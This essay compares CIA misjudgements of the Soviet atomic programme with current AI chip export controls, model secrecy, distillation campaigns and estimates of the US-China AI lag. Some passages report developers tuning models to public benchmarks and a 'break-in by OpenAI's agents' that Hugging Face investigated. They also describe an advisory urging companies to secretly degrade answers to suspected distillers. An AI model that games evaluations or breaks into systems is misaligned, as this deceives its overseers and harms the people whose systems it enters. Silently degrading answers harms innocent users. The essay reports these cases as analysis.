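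The Soviets were also working deposits in the Urals by 1946, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them (Steury). In Central Asia, the Soviets could build on decades of prospecting that began with a radium mine discovered at the end of the nineteenth century (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). The analysts did know that the Soviets were searching for uranium. A German physicist who had interviewed for a job in Moscow reported that a former director of the Jáchymov mines was prospecting near Tashkent. Even so, the analysts' estimate of Soviet reserves assumed that the search would find very little.

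### The Bitterfeld calcium

The reserve figure did the most harm when analysts used it to dismiss the calcium that the Bitterfeld works was making for the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* gives an insider's step-by-step account of their reasoning.

The analysts first asked whether the calcium had an ordinary use. The amount alone did not settle this, because during the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of fairly pure calcium for radio tubes and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American output for non-atomic purposes was 3 to 5 tons a year, but this was an imperfect comparison because the Americans normally made their reactor uranium with magnesium, which was cheaper. The purity was much better evidence. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron, a limit that makers of radio tubes had no reason to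 set. Boron matters in a reactor because it absorbs neutrons and can stop a chain reaction.

The analysts then worked out how much uranium the Soviets could produce with the 30 tons of calcium they had ordered per month. It takes two calcium atoms to free one uranium atom from its compound. Two calcium atoms weigh 80 units and a uranium atom 238, so a ton of calcium can yield at most nearly three tons of uranium. Allowing for waste, the analysts assumed two tons, which gave 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their report of 1 June 1947, they concluded that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about the same as two Hanford reactors.

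Finally, they compared this with their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply, which was 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They thought this was too little for so large a project. Other information suggested that the Soviet programme was going badly, so they settled on the very small pilot reactor.

The two lines of evidence conflicted, and the analysts assumed that they should discount the calcium order. But a government that orders enough calcium for 60 tons of uranium a month presumably expects to have the uranium. The people who placed the order knew more about Soviet ore than anyone in Washington, so the order was evidence that the reserve estimate was too low. Lowenhaupt recalls that this possibility did not occur to anyone. Planners can order too much or hope for ore they never find, so the evidence wasn't conclusive, but it should have made the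 analysts less sure of the reserve estimate.

The conclusion did not follow even if the reserve figure was right. The oxide in hand contained about 436 tons of uranium, more than twice what Kurchatov had asked for. In 1949 the analysts assumed that two large reactors needed 200 tons for their first loading and 500 tons a year after that. At that rate, the ore in hand and the reserves together would have kept both running for nearly five years. Limited reserves could restrict the size of a later Soviet arsenal, but a first test needed far less uranium.

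Not every mistake in the report came from the analysts' assumptions about ore. The Soviets did have only a small reactor in June 1947. It had started on Christmas Day 1946, about five months before the date from which the analysts counted. Adding the American interval of just over 31 months to Christmas 1946 gives early August 1949, three weeks before the actual Soviet test. The analysts' earliest date was wrong mainly because they did not know when the reactor had started. They missed a clue in the Soviet purity requirements for calcium, which suddenly became more realistic in February 1947 because the new reactor had given the physicists measurements to work from. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to a smaller test assembly. Their belief in an ore shortage and in the effect of export controls better explains why their most probable date was as late as 1953.

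The analysts would have had better reason to doubt the figure of 60 tons if they had looked at the plant's actual output. Steury describes the 30 tons a month as shipments, but Lowenhaupt says it was what the Soviets required. A British intelligence report in the National Security Archive puts production of distilled calcium from April 1946 to the end of 1947 at 112 tons, less than four months' worth of the order. About half of that was reasonably pure, and at two tons of uranium per ton of calcium, it would still yield 112 tons of uranium, enough for Kurchatov's experimental reactor and a large part of his production reactor.

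Equipment problems, including a shortage of vacuum pumps, were the plant's main constraint. Several stills had to share a pump, and when it broke down they all stopped. One supplier of pumps was in the American zone of Germany, and in mid-1947 the American command stopped all shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone. Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can say how much this slowed the Soviet project, but he is certain that it forced Soviet and allied industries to make a wider range of goods themselves.

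British and American intelligence also planned to sabotage the calcium. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran the British side, and his American colleague Charles Campbell proposed adding a form of boron that strongly absorbs neutrons, so that the uranium would be useless in a reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission supplied the boron. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year. Raw calcium needed a larger dose, and the agent there refused to add it because he thought he would be caught. The Soviet test ended the plan. So at least some officials took the calcium seriously enough to risk an agent's life while the official estimates still discounted it.

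The estimates improved only in part. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman from the director of central intelligence, acknowledged that earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. The analysts raised their forecast of the 1955 Soviet stockpile to at most 20 bombs if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950, but they kept 1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. In mid-1949 they estimated that the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to produce 1,500 tons of uranium, while their estimate based on ore was 850 tons probable and 1,320 possible. They resolved the discrepancy by assuming that the Soviets had one large reactor instead of two. Soviet production reactor power grew from 100 megawatts with the first reactor to perhaps 700 to 800 in total by the mid-1950s, so the calcium estimate had been a fair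 guide to the programme's later growth.

### Controls on advanced chips

The United States now restricts chips in much the way it once restricted uranium. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just outside the limits, and a year later the department tightened the rules to cover those too. In December 2024 it extended the rules to the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China.

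Washington has since relaxed some of these export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, with a cap on Chinese sales relative to American ones. It was still licensing some sales that autumn. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. But a licence does not guarantee a sale. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

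Smuggling makes the number of advanced chips in China uncertain. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. The case shows that smuggling happens on a large scale, but it is little help in estimating the total.

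Estimates of China's own production vary too. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Production figures also leave out stocks. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to get more than two million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, despite the controls. Huawei's main chip uses two pieces, so this was enough for up to a million chips, or five years' production at Kessler's maximum rate. The stock eased Huawei's shortage roughly as captured German uranium had eased Kurchatov's.

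### Doing the same work with fewer chips

Better methods for designing and training models reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given ability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

This gives a rough way to turn an advantage in chips into a lead. Suppose a leader has *R* times as much computing power as its rival, both have the same algorithms, and the computing power needed for a fixed milestone halves every *h* months. If the rival's computing power stays the same, it reaches the milestone *h* × log₂*R* months after the leader. A tenfold advantage then gives a lead of about 27 months, or 17 to 47 months over the range of *h* that Ho and his colleagues give. If the rival also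 doubles its computing power every year, the 27-month lead shrinks to about 16 months. The rival can shorten it further by training on the outputs of the leader's model.

The calculation is for a fixed milestone. The leader can use the same improved algorithms on its larger stock of chips to reach the next milestone, so it may stay just as far ahead. Developers with few chips may also benefit less from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains depend on scale and are much smaller for small models. If so, a rival with a tenth of the chips would take longer to catch up than the formula suggests.

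### Whether controls lengthen a lead

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Stalin could send people to look for ore, but to make advanced chips China would have to reproduce machines that only a few companies can build, with the help of thousands of specialised suppliers. A bomb programme also needs only a limited amount of uranium to reach its first test, while an AI developer needs chips for every new model and every user it serves. A chip shortage can therefore limit what a country does even if it doesn't prevent a first success. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had a reason to complain about the ban, but he also knew the company's problems first-hand.

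But a buyer who cannot count on foreign supplies has a strong reason to pay for domestic ones, even if they are worse. The controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the money and experience it gains help it improve. Developers who are short of chips also work harder to use them efficiently. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the reduced-performance chips Nvidia had made for China, and it published its methods for anyone to use. By this argument, controls delay a rival by a few years but also make it independent of American suppliers, so the United States can't put it under the same pressure again.

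China began trying to replace foreign chips well before the controls, setting up a state investment fund in 2014, but the controls probably made the effort more urgent. How much time they gain depends on whether the substitutes improve faster than the chips China would otherwise have bought. Licensed H200 sales complicate this because they ease the shortage but also take customers from Huawei. The history of uranium does not settle the question, but it suggests that a shortage can both delay a country and push it to find its own supply. The uranium shortage delayed the Soviets and also gave them a reason to search Saxony intensively.

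The Soviet case gives clearer guidance on forecasting, because it shows that a control can work and still mislead those who rely on it. The Trust did deny the Soviets most of the world's good ore, and this success made the reserve figure look like a firm limit on what they could do. An official who adds up licensed sales, estimated smuggling and Huawei's reported output gets a similar figure for China's chip supply. If a Chinese company then orders power and cooling for far more chips than that total allows, the total may be too low.

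## Secrets, spying and the proof that a thing can be done

The Combined Development Trust could keep uranium ore from the Soviet Union by buying it, but knowledge is harder to keep from a rival. The leader in a technology may try to protect three kinds of knowledge: that something can be done, how to do it, and the practical skill of doing it. The Soviets got a good deal of all three from abroad, and American forecasters took almost none of this into account.

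### Knowing that it would work

*Proof of feasibility* is the knowledge that a thing can be done, which everyone gains from the first success. Ord calls it a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It was valuable because governments did not know even roughly how much a bomb would cost, or whether it would take years or decades. He compares their position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets anything. A government that gives up halfway through a bomb programme has spent the money without getting a bomb. Once it knows that a bomb works, it can spend with much less fear of waste.

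According to Ord, the Soviets expanded their bomb programme in 1942, after their spies reported early that year that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. The programme still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The Soviets expanded it again immediately after Hiroshima, but proof that a bomb was possible may not have been the only reason. Hiroshima also showed Stalin that a rival had the weapon and would use it, which was a reason to hurry even if he had never doubted that one could be built.

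Soviet scientists inferred from American secrecy that the United States must be working on a bomb. Szilard had persuaded colleagues in 1940 to hold back their results, and the Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. Ord is not sure that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this clue.

Withholding results may have worked in one case. Szilard stopped Enrico Fermi, who was to build the first reactor, from publishing his finding that graphite was a good moderator. Publication could have alerted German physicists to their own faulty measurement. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of classification from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if the Germans had learned of the American result. But according to Ord, Soviet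 physicists had measured graphite correctly and published the result in 1940 in *Physical Review*, an American journal. The Germans apparently overlooked it, so American silence was at most part of the reason they never found their mistake.

The Soviets overlooked published research too. In 1940, *Physical Review* also printed the American discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Soviet physicists found the article three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium and they knew what to look for.

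### A secret revealed by deleting it

Groves expected the project's scientists to disperse after the war and knew that he could not stop all of them from talking. He therefore commissioned a public account, the Smyth Report, and released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves intended the report to set the limits of what scientists could discuss, so that the government could prosecute anyone who gave away the key secrets he had kept out of it. The report covered isotope separation, reactors and the making of plutonium, but left out implosion and certain other technical details.

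One of those details got into the first edition by mistake, in a sentence that mentioned reactor poisoning. In reactor poisoning, a fission product builds up inside a reactor and absorbs neutrons, which can stop the chain reaction. The Americans deleted the sentence from the second edition. Within a few months the Soviets had compared the two editions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the importance of the problem, which they might well have missed otherwise.

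Otherwise the Smyth Report was less useful to the Soviets than it would have been to anyone else, because they already knew much of what was in it. They used it mainly to confirm their spies' reports, which were not always reliable.

### What reached Moscow, and when

Most of the knowledge of how to build a bomb reached Moscow in documents. In 1944 Kurchatov noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. After the war another Soviet source put the total at 10,000 pages. The table combines Ord's list of the most important leaks with his notes on individual spies.

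| Date | Source | Information |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report, the British study that judged a bomb practicable |
| Early 1942 | Several | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Perhaps Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme | Reactors could run on natural uranium, and would make plutonium for a bomb |
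| Spring 1943 | "Perseus", an unidentified physicist | 237 abstracts or summaries of secret research papers |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos | Description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium |
| February 1945 | Perhaps Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
| March 1945 | Unknown | Implosion could be a useful technique |
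| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | The explosive lenses, and the initiator that starts the chain reaction |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | Very detailed information on the implosion bomb |

Some of the dates are doubtful. Hall is supposed to have described the implosion bomb five months before Moscow learned that implosion could be useful, and Ord does not explain the discrepancy.

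The summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow at about the same time as the British results reached American scientists, or slightly earlier. Britain had sent the report to Washington, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, had filed it away without showing it to the scientists.

Knowing that a thing is possible can be enough for a capable team to work out how to do it. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator form a uniform mixture, and they calculated in 1940 that such a reactor needs enriched uranium, which they could not make. The most useful message of March 1943, and one of the shortest, was that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then looked at other arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator.

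The Soviet Union gained practical skill from German specialists. Nikolaus Riehl had worked for Auergesellschaft, a German company that made uranium metal during the war. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that he had left Germany with six of his co-workers. According to Steury, a German physicist who visited them in 1946 at Elektrostal, a new complex near Moscow, reported that they were processing uranium on a production scale. Few people outside the Manhattan Project had their experience of making uranium metal.

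### How much time the spying saved

The usual estimate is that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Ord cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the higher figure, which rests mainly on how early the Soviets learned of the plutonium route. They learned of it in March 1943. Without spies they would have learned of it 29 months later, in August 1945, presumably from the Smyth Report.

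But the Soviets could not use all of those 29 months. In 1943 they had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needs about 50. If the uranium shortage set the date of their first reactor, as Kurchatov's remark about the captured German stock suggests, learning about plutonium earlier would not have let them make it much earlier. The early news was still of some use, because they started building heavy-water plants in 1943. They might also have thought of plutonium themselves, since American, German and British physicists all worked it out from theory in 1940 and 1941. The uranium shortage and the chance of independent discovery both favour a figure below two years. The later information on implosion favours a higher one, because implosion was the hardest part of the American design work.

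If the usual estimate is right, the Soviets would have tested their first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without spies. Szilard's forecast of October 1951 would then have been nearly exact. The CIA's most probable date of mid-1953 would still have been two or three years late, so spying accounts for about a quarter to a half of the agency's error. Spying explains little of the error in Groves's forecast to the Senate, which was up to 16 years late.

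The CIA's analysts left espionage out of their timetable. According to Steury, they also made no allowance for published information, for German scientists, or for the Soviets' certainty that a bomb would work. They had reason to think about spies, because in 1946 a British court had convicted Alan Nunn May, a physicist who gave the Soviets documents and uranium samples. But the analysts reasoned that the Soviets had too little high-grade ore to benefit from anything they had stolen. This was a mistake even if the ore figures were right, because knowledge can reduce how much ore a country needs. For example, a heavy-water reactor takes 1 or 2 tonnes of uranium by Ord's figures, although heavy water is hard to get.

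In July 1950, more than ten months after the Soviet test and four months after Fuchs's conviction, the agency still denied that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

### How knowledge about AI gets out

When a company puts a new AI model on sale, its rivals learn that such a model is possible and can try it. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering does much better at mathematics and programming. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way, and published an account of how it trained the model. OpenAI's success was probably less of a revelation than Hiroshima, because large AI companies already believed in AI enough to spend heavily on it, but they did learn which line of research worked.

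A developer can reveal that a capability is possible without selling the model that has it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but judged it too dangerous for general release. Five months later an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The comparison covers only one ability, and it appears in a report that urges Washington to support American open-weight models. It is also unclear how Zhipu caught up, since American agencies accuse the company of copying from other American models in the same period.

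Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Groves could threaten his scientists with prosecution, but an AI researcher who joins a competitor usually breaks no law by remembering which experiments failed. The researcher also brings practical skill, much of it never written down. California, where most American frontier developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

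Stealing a model's weights would give a rival more than the Soviets got from their spies. The Soviets had a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1945 and needed another 3 years and 10 months to make the plutonium and test one. A rival who copies the weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. But the weights do not show how the developer trained the model, so the rival falls behind again when the developer releases its next model.

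In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale. Level 3 security should keep out criminals, but perhaps not a state such as China, as Gupta explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The newspaper relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the story, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes. Anthropic's own admission in an August risk report is stronger evidence. The company said its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level, though it was less well placed to judge its competitors.

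### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A rival can send a stronger model a very large number of questions and train its own model to give similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights or its developer's methods. Nobody could learn to build an atomic bomb by watching one explode, but each answer from an AI model can help a rival reproduce some of that model's abilities.

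Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but objects when competitors distil a developer's models without permission. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused Alibaba of a campaign larger than the other three combined, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In September 2026, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

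The American government went further that month in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from its signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies. The advisory names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also asserts that distillation has made their development significantly faster and cheaper, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

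The advisory lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But most of them came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, and a few, such as GPT-5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may be referring to DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but the list cannot explain how DeepSeek built the original R1, which surprised Washington.

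*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. It also mentions a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. American developers have a commercial interest in blaming copying for their rivals' progress, but they also have the usage records, so their counts of exchanges are probably more reliable than their judgments of how much the copying helped. Judging that requires knowing how well the Chinese companies would have done without it, and historians have the same difficulty with Soviet spying. Distillation mostly teaches a model what another model can already do, so it is better for staying close behind a leader than for overtaking one.

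The agencies accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026. If that is correct, the data reached a competitor's model within about three months.

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union, then an ally, officially asked the United States for a kilogram of purified uranium. The United States agreed, but sent uranium that it had deliberately left impure. The agencies now advise AI companies to use a similar defence against suspected distillers, by altering the answers they receive or switching them to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A company that suspects the wrong customer will give worse answers to someone who has done nothing wrong. Tom's Hardware points out that foreign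 developers also buy records of other people's legitimate conversations, a practice that a company can hardly detect from its own traffic.

### Ord's argument about leaks and safety

Ord argues that there would be no time to make AI more powerful first and work on safety and control just before it reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. Despite wartime secrecy and Los Alamos's desert site, the key ideas of the British and American programmes reached the Soviets roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Peacetime companies will probably find secrets harder to keep. Even if one of them kept secrets as well as Los Alamos did, its rivals would be only just behind it as it approached general intelligence, and its lead would give it almost no time to work on safety. Safety research therefore has to proceed alongside the work of making AI more powerful.

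His range fits some of the dates in his history. The MAUD report leaked in two months. The plutonium secret leaked about two years after American chemists isolated the element in early 1941, but nearly three years after May 1940, when the Americans worked out on paper that it should make a bomb. We know much less about ideas that never leaked, so the list may make secrecy look less effective than it was.

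The claim that leaked ideas will put rivals close behind is more doubtful. The Soviets had most of the important ideas by the end of 1945 but were still almost four years behind, because they had to find uranium and build reactors. An AI rival with a stolen method may likewise be short of chips. If it already has enough chips, it could catch up in months, and in that case Ord's argument is stronger for AI than for the bomb. His advice on safety holds even if the lead turns out to be longer, because a developer cannot know in advance how long it will be.

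Ord raises the objection that Soviet spying may have had unusual advantages, since none of the other wartime powers had comparable success. The Soviets had built up spy networks before the war, and communism was popular among Western students and intellectuals. One American who studied at Cambridge estimated that its Socialist Society had grown to 600 members, about a quarter of them in communist cells. The Soviet Union was also an ally for most of this period. Its officers called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease", after the American aid programme, and flew it out from the airfield used for that aid. They rarely offered physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better.

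Ord partly accepts this, but guesses that spying will remain effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did. The accusations of distillation support his case better than that speculation does, because a company can distil a rival's model with accounts and money, without needing an inside spy like Fuchs. But the company gains abilities rather than the ideas behind them, so distillation is not good evidence that research secrets will leak at the wartime rate.

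### Locking down laboratories and classifying research

One answer to leaks is much tighter security at laboratories. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that protection against a state like China would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting what employees can access. She added that this could slow the development of AI models, as Gupta reports. A developer would then give up some of its lead to protect the rest. These measures would make weights harder to steal, but they would not prevent distillation as long as the company sells access to the model.

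Restricting open-weight models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit these models, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus had mistaken Hugging Face's reverse engineering for an attack. The article also warns that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so attackers benefit too.

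Mark and Scher examine a proposal to classify AI research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, the law under which the American government classifies nuclear research. Federal agencies would decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, including those made outside government, and publishing them anyway would have much the same consequences as publishing other classified information. The main purpose would be to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors, though Mark and Scher also mention rival states. They note that few countries have nuclear weapons and that no non-state group is widely reported to have one. Secrecy may have contributed to that, but so has the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium.

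Mark and Scher expect the courts to be the biggest obstacle. The US First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too. An order that stops researchers from publishing is a *prior restraint*, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which is hard to do for a paper whose dangerous application may be years away. Mark and Scher still consider classification a sound policy if Congress drafts the law carefully, but they warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

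Classification would also hurt the leader in some cases. The American bomb programme overlooked the need for fast neutrons for two years, until British scientists pointed it out. A classified AI laboratory would have fewer outsiders to correct it. An American classification law would not stop DeepSeek from publishing its methods, which anyone can read, including American developers.

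## How long the American lead in AI is thought to be, and who holds the facts

In the second half of 2026, published estimates of the American lead over China in AI ranged from a few weeks to nine months. These estimates were based on much better evidence than the CIA had in 1948, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and outsiders can test them. But the testers chose different milestones and could not test unreleased Chinese models.

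### Measuring a lag in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models reached a given score an average of seven months after American ones. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also estimates how far open-weight models lag closed ones, regardless of country. In October 2025 it put this lag at three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts it at four months for the period since January 2026. These shorter figures don't measure the Chinese lag, though they are easy to mistake for it because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Some open-weight models are American, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max,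 are closed.

Edwards and Emberson also give the gap as 8 points. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points should correspond to nearly seven months, not four. The 8-point and four-month figures are compatible because progress was unusually fast last winter. In the table Epoch AI published with the finding, OpenAI went from 149.7 points with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to 157.7 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a gain of 8 points in under four months. If the leader moved quickly through the range of scores a follower is now in, the follower is fewer months behind, even if the gap in ability is as large as before.

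The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has 151.6 points, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about nine months of progress, more than twice the lag. Other recent models' intervals also extend further above their scores than below them, so part of the uncertainty is probably common to all of them and affects the gap less than it affects the individual scores. Even so, the change in the lag from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

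The American government makes its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, giving each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales the abilities so that a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

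CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave it 800 points, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

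La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* (September 2026) put the best Chinese models nine months behind "according to the American government itself", without naming a document. The nearest official figure is eight months. By the time the article appeared, CAISI had tested a newer Chinese model and found a shorter lag.

### Four lags for the same model

Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with American models overall and on cyber tasks, and reports Z.ai's own claim about coding. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) provides a fourth comparison, using the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The lags below are calculated from release dates, except yaroslavvb's, which is as published.

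| Who measured | What | American model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | All tasks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.2 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 solved 75% and Opus 4.8 solved 87%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by six points on the public test and by 36 on the unpublished one.

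*How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds the same pattern more widely, with the public ones understating the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for public tests, and some have a strong financial reason to. Z.ai, for example, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose roughly tenfold to $65 billion by July. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that benchmark scores directly affect Z.ai's share price, and guesses that the company cares slightly more about such scores than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

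Easy tests also hide differences between models. On the three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was never more than three percentage points behind GPT-5.5, because both were close to full marks, but on PortBench it was 34 points behind. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3 percent between the two countries' top models, the lowest on record. Converting that figure into months would require knowing how hard the tests were and how fast scores on them had been rising.

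Some errors make the Chinese lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks often have outside companies host Chinese models so that the developer never sees the questions, but *How far behind are open models* warns that some hosts may run a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI has a stake in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But for the DeepSeek evaluation it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

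The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, compared with four months on Epoch's general index. So GLM-5.2's four lags can all be correct, because each refers to a different milestone. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the four-month lag on cyber tasks matters more than the six-month lag overall.

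### Kimi K3 and the four months that followed

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead gone, and said American leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Five days later Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had just released a strong model of its own.)

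The claim of "weeks" had a basis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out in June, so if no earlier public model had matched Kimi K3's score, the lag on that index was less than seven weeks.

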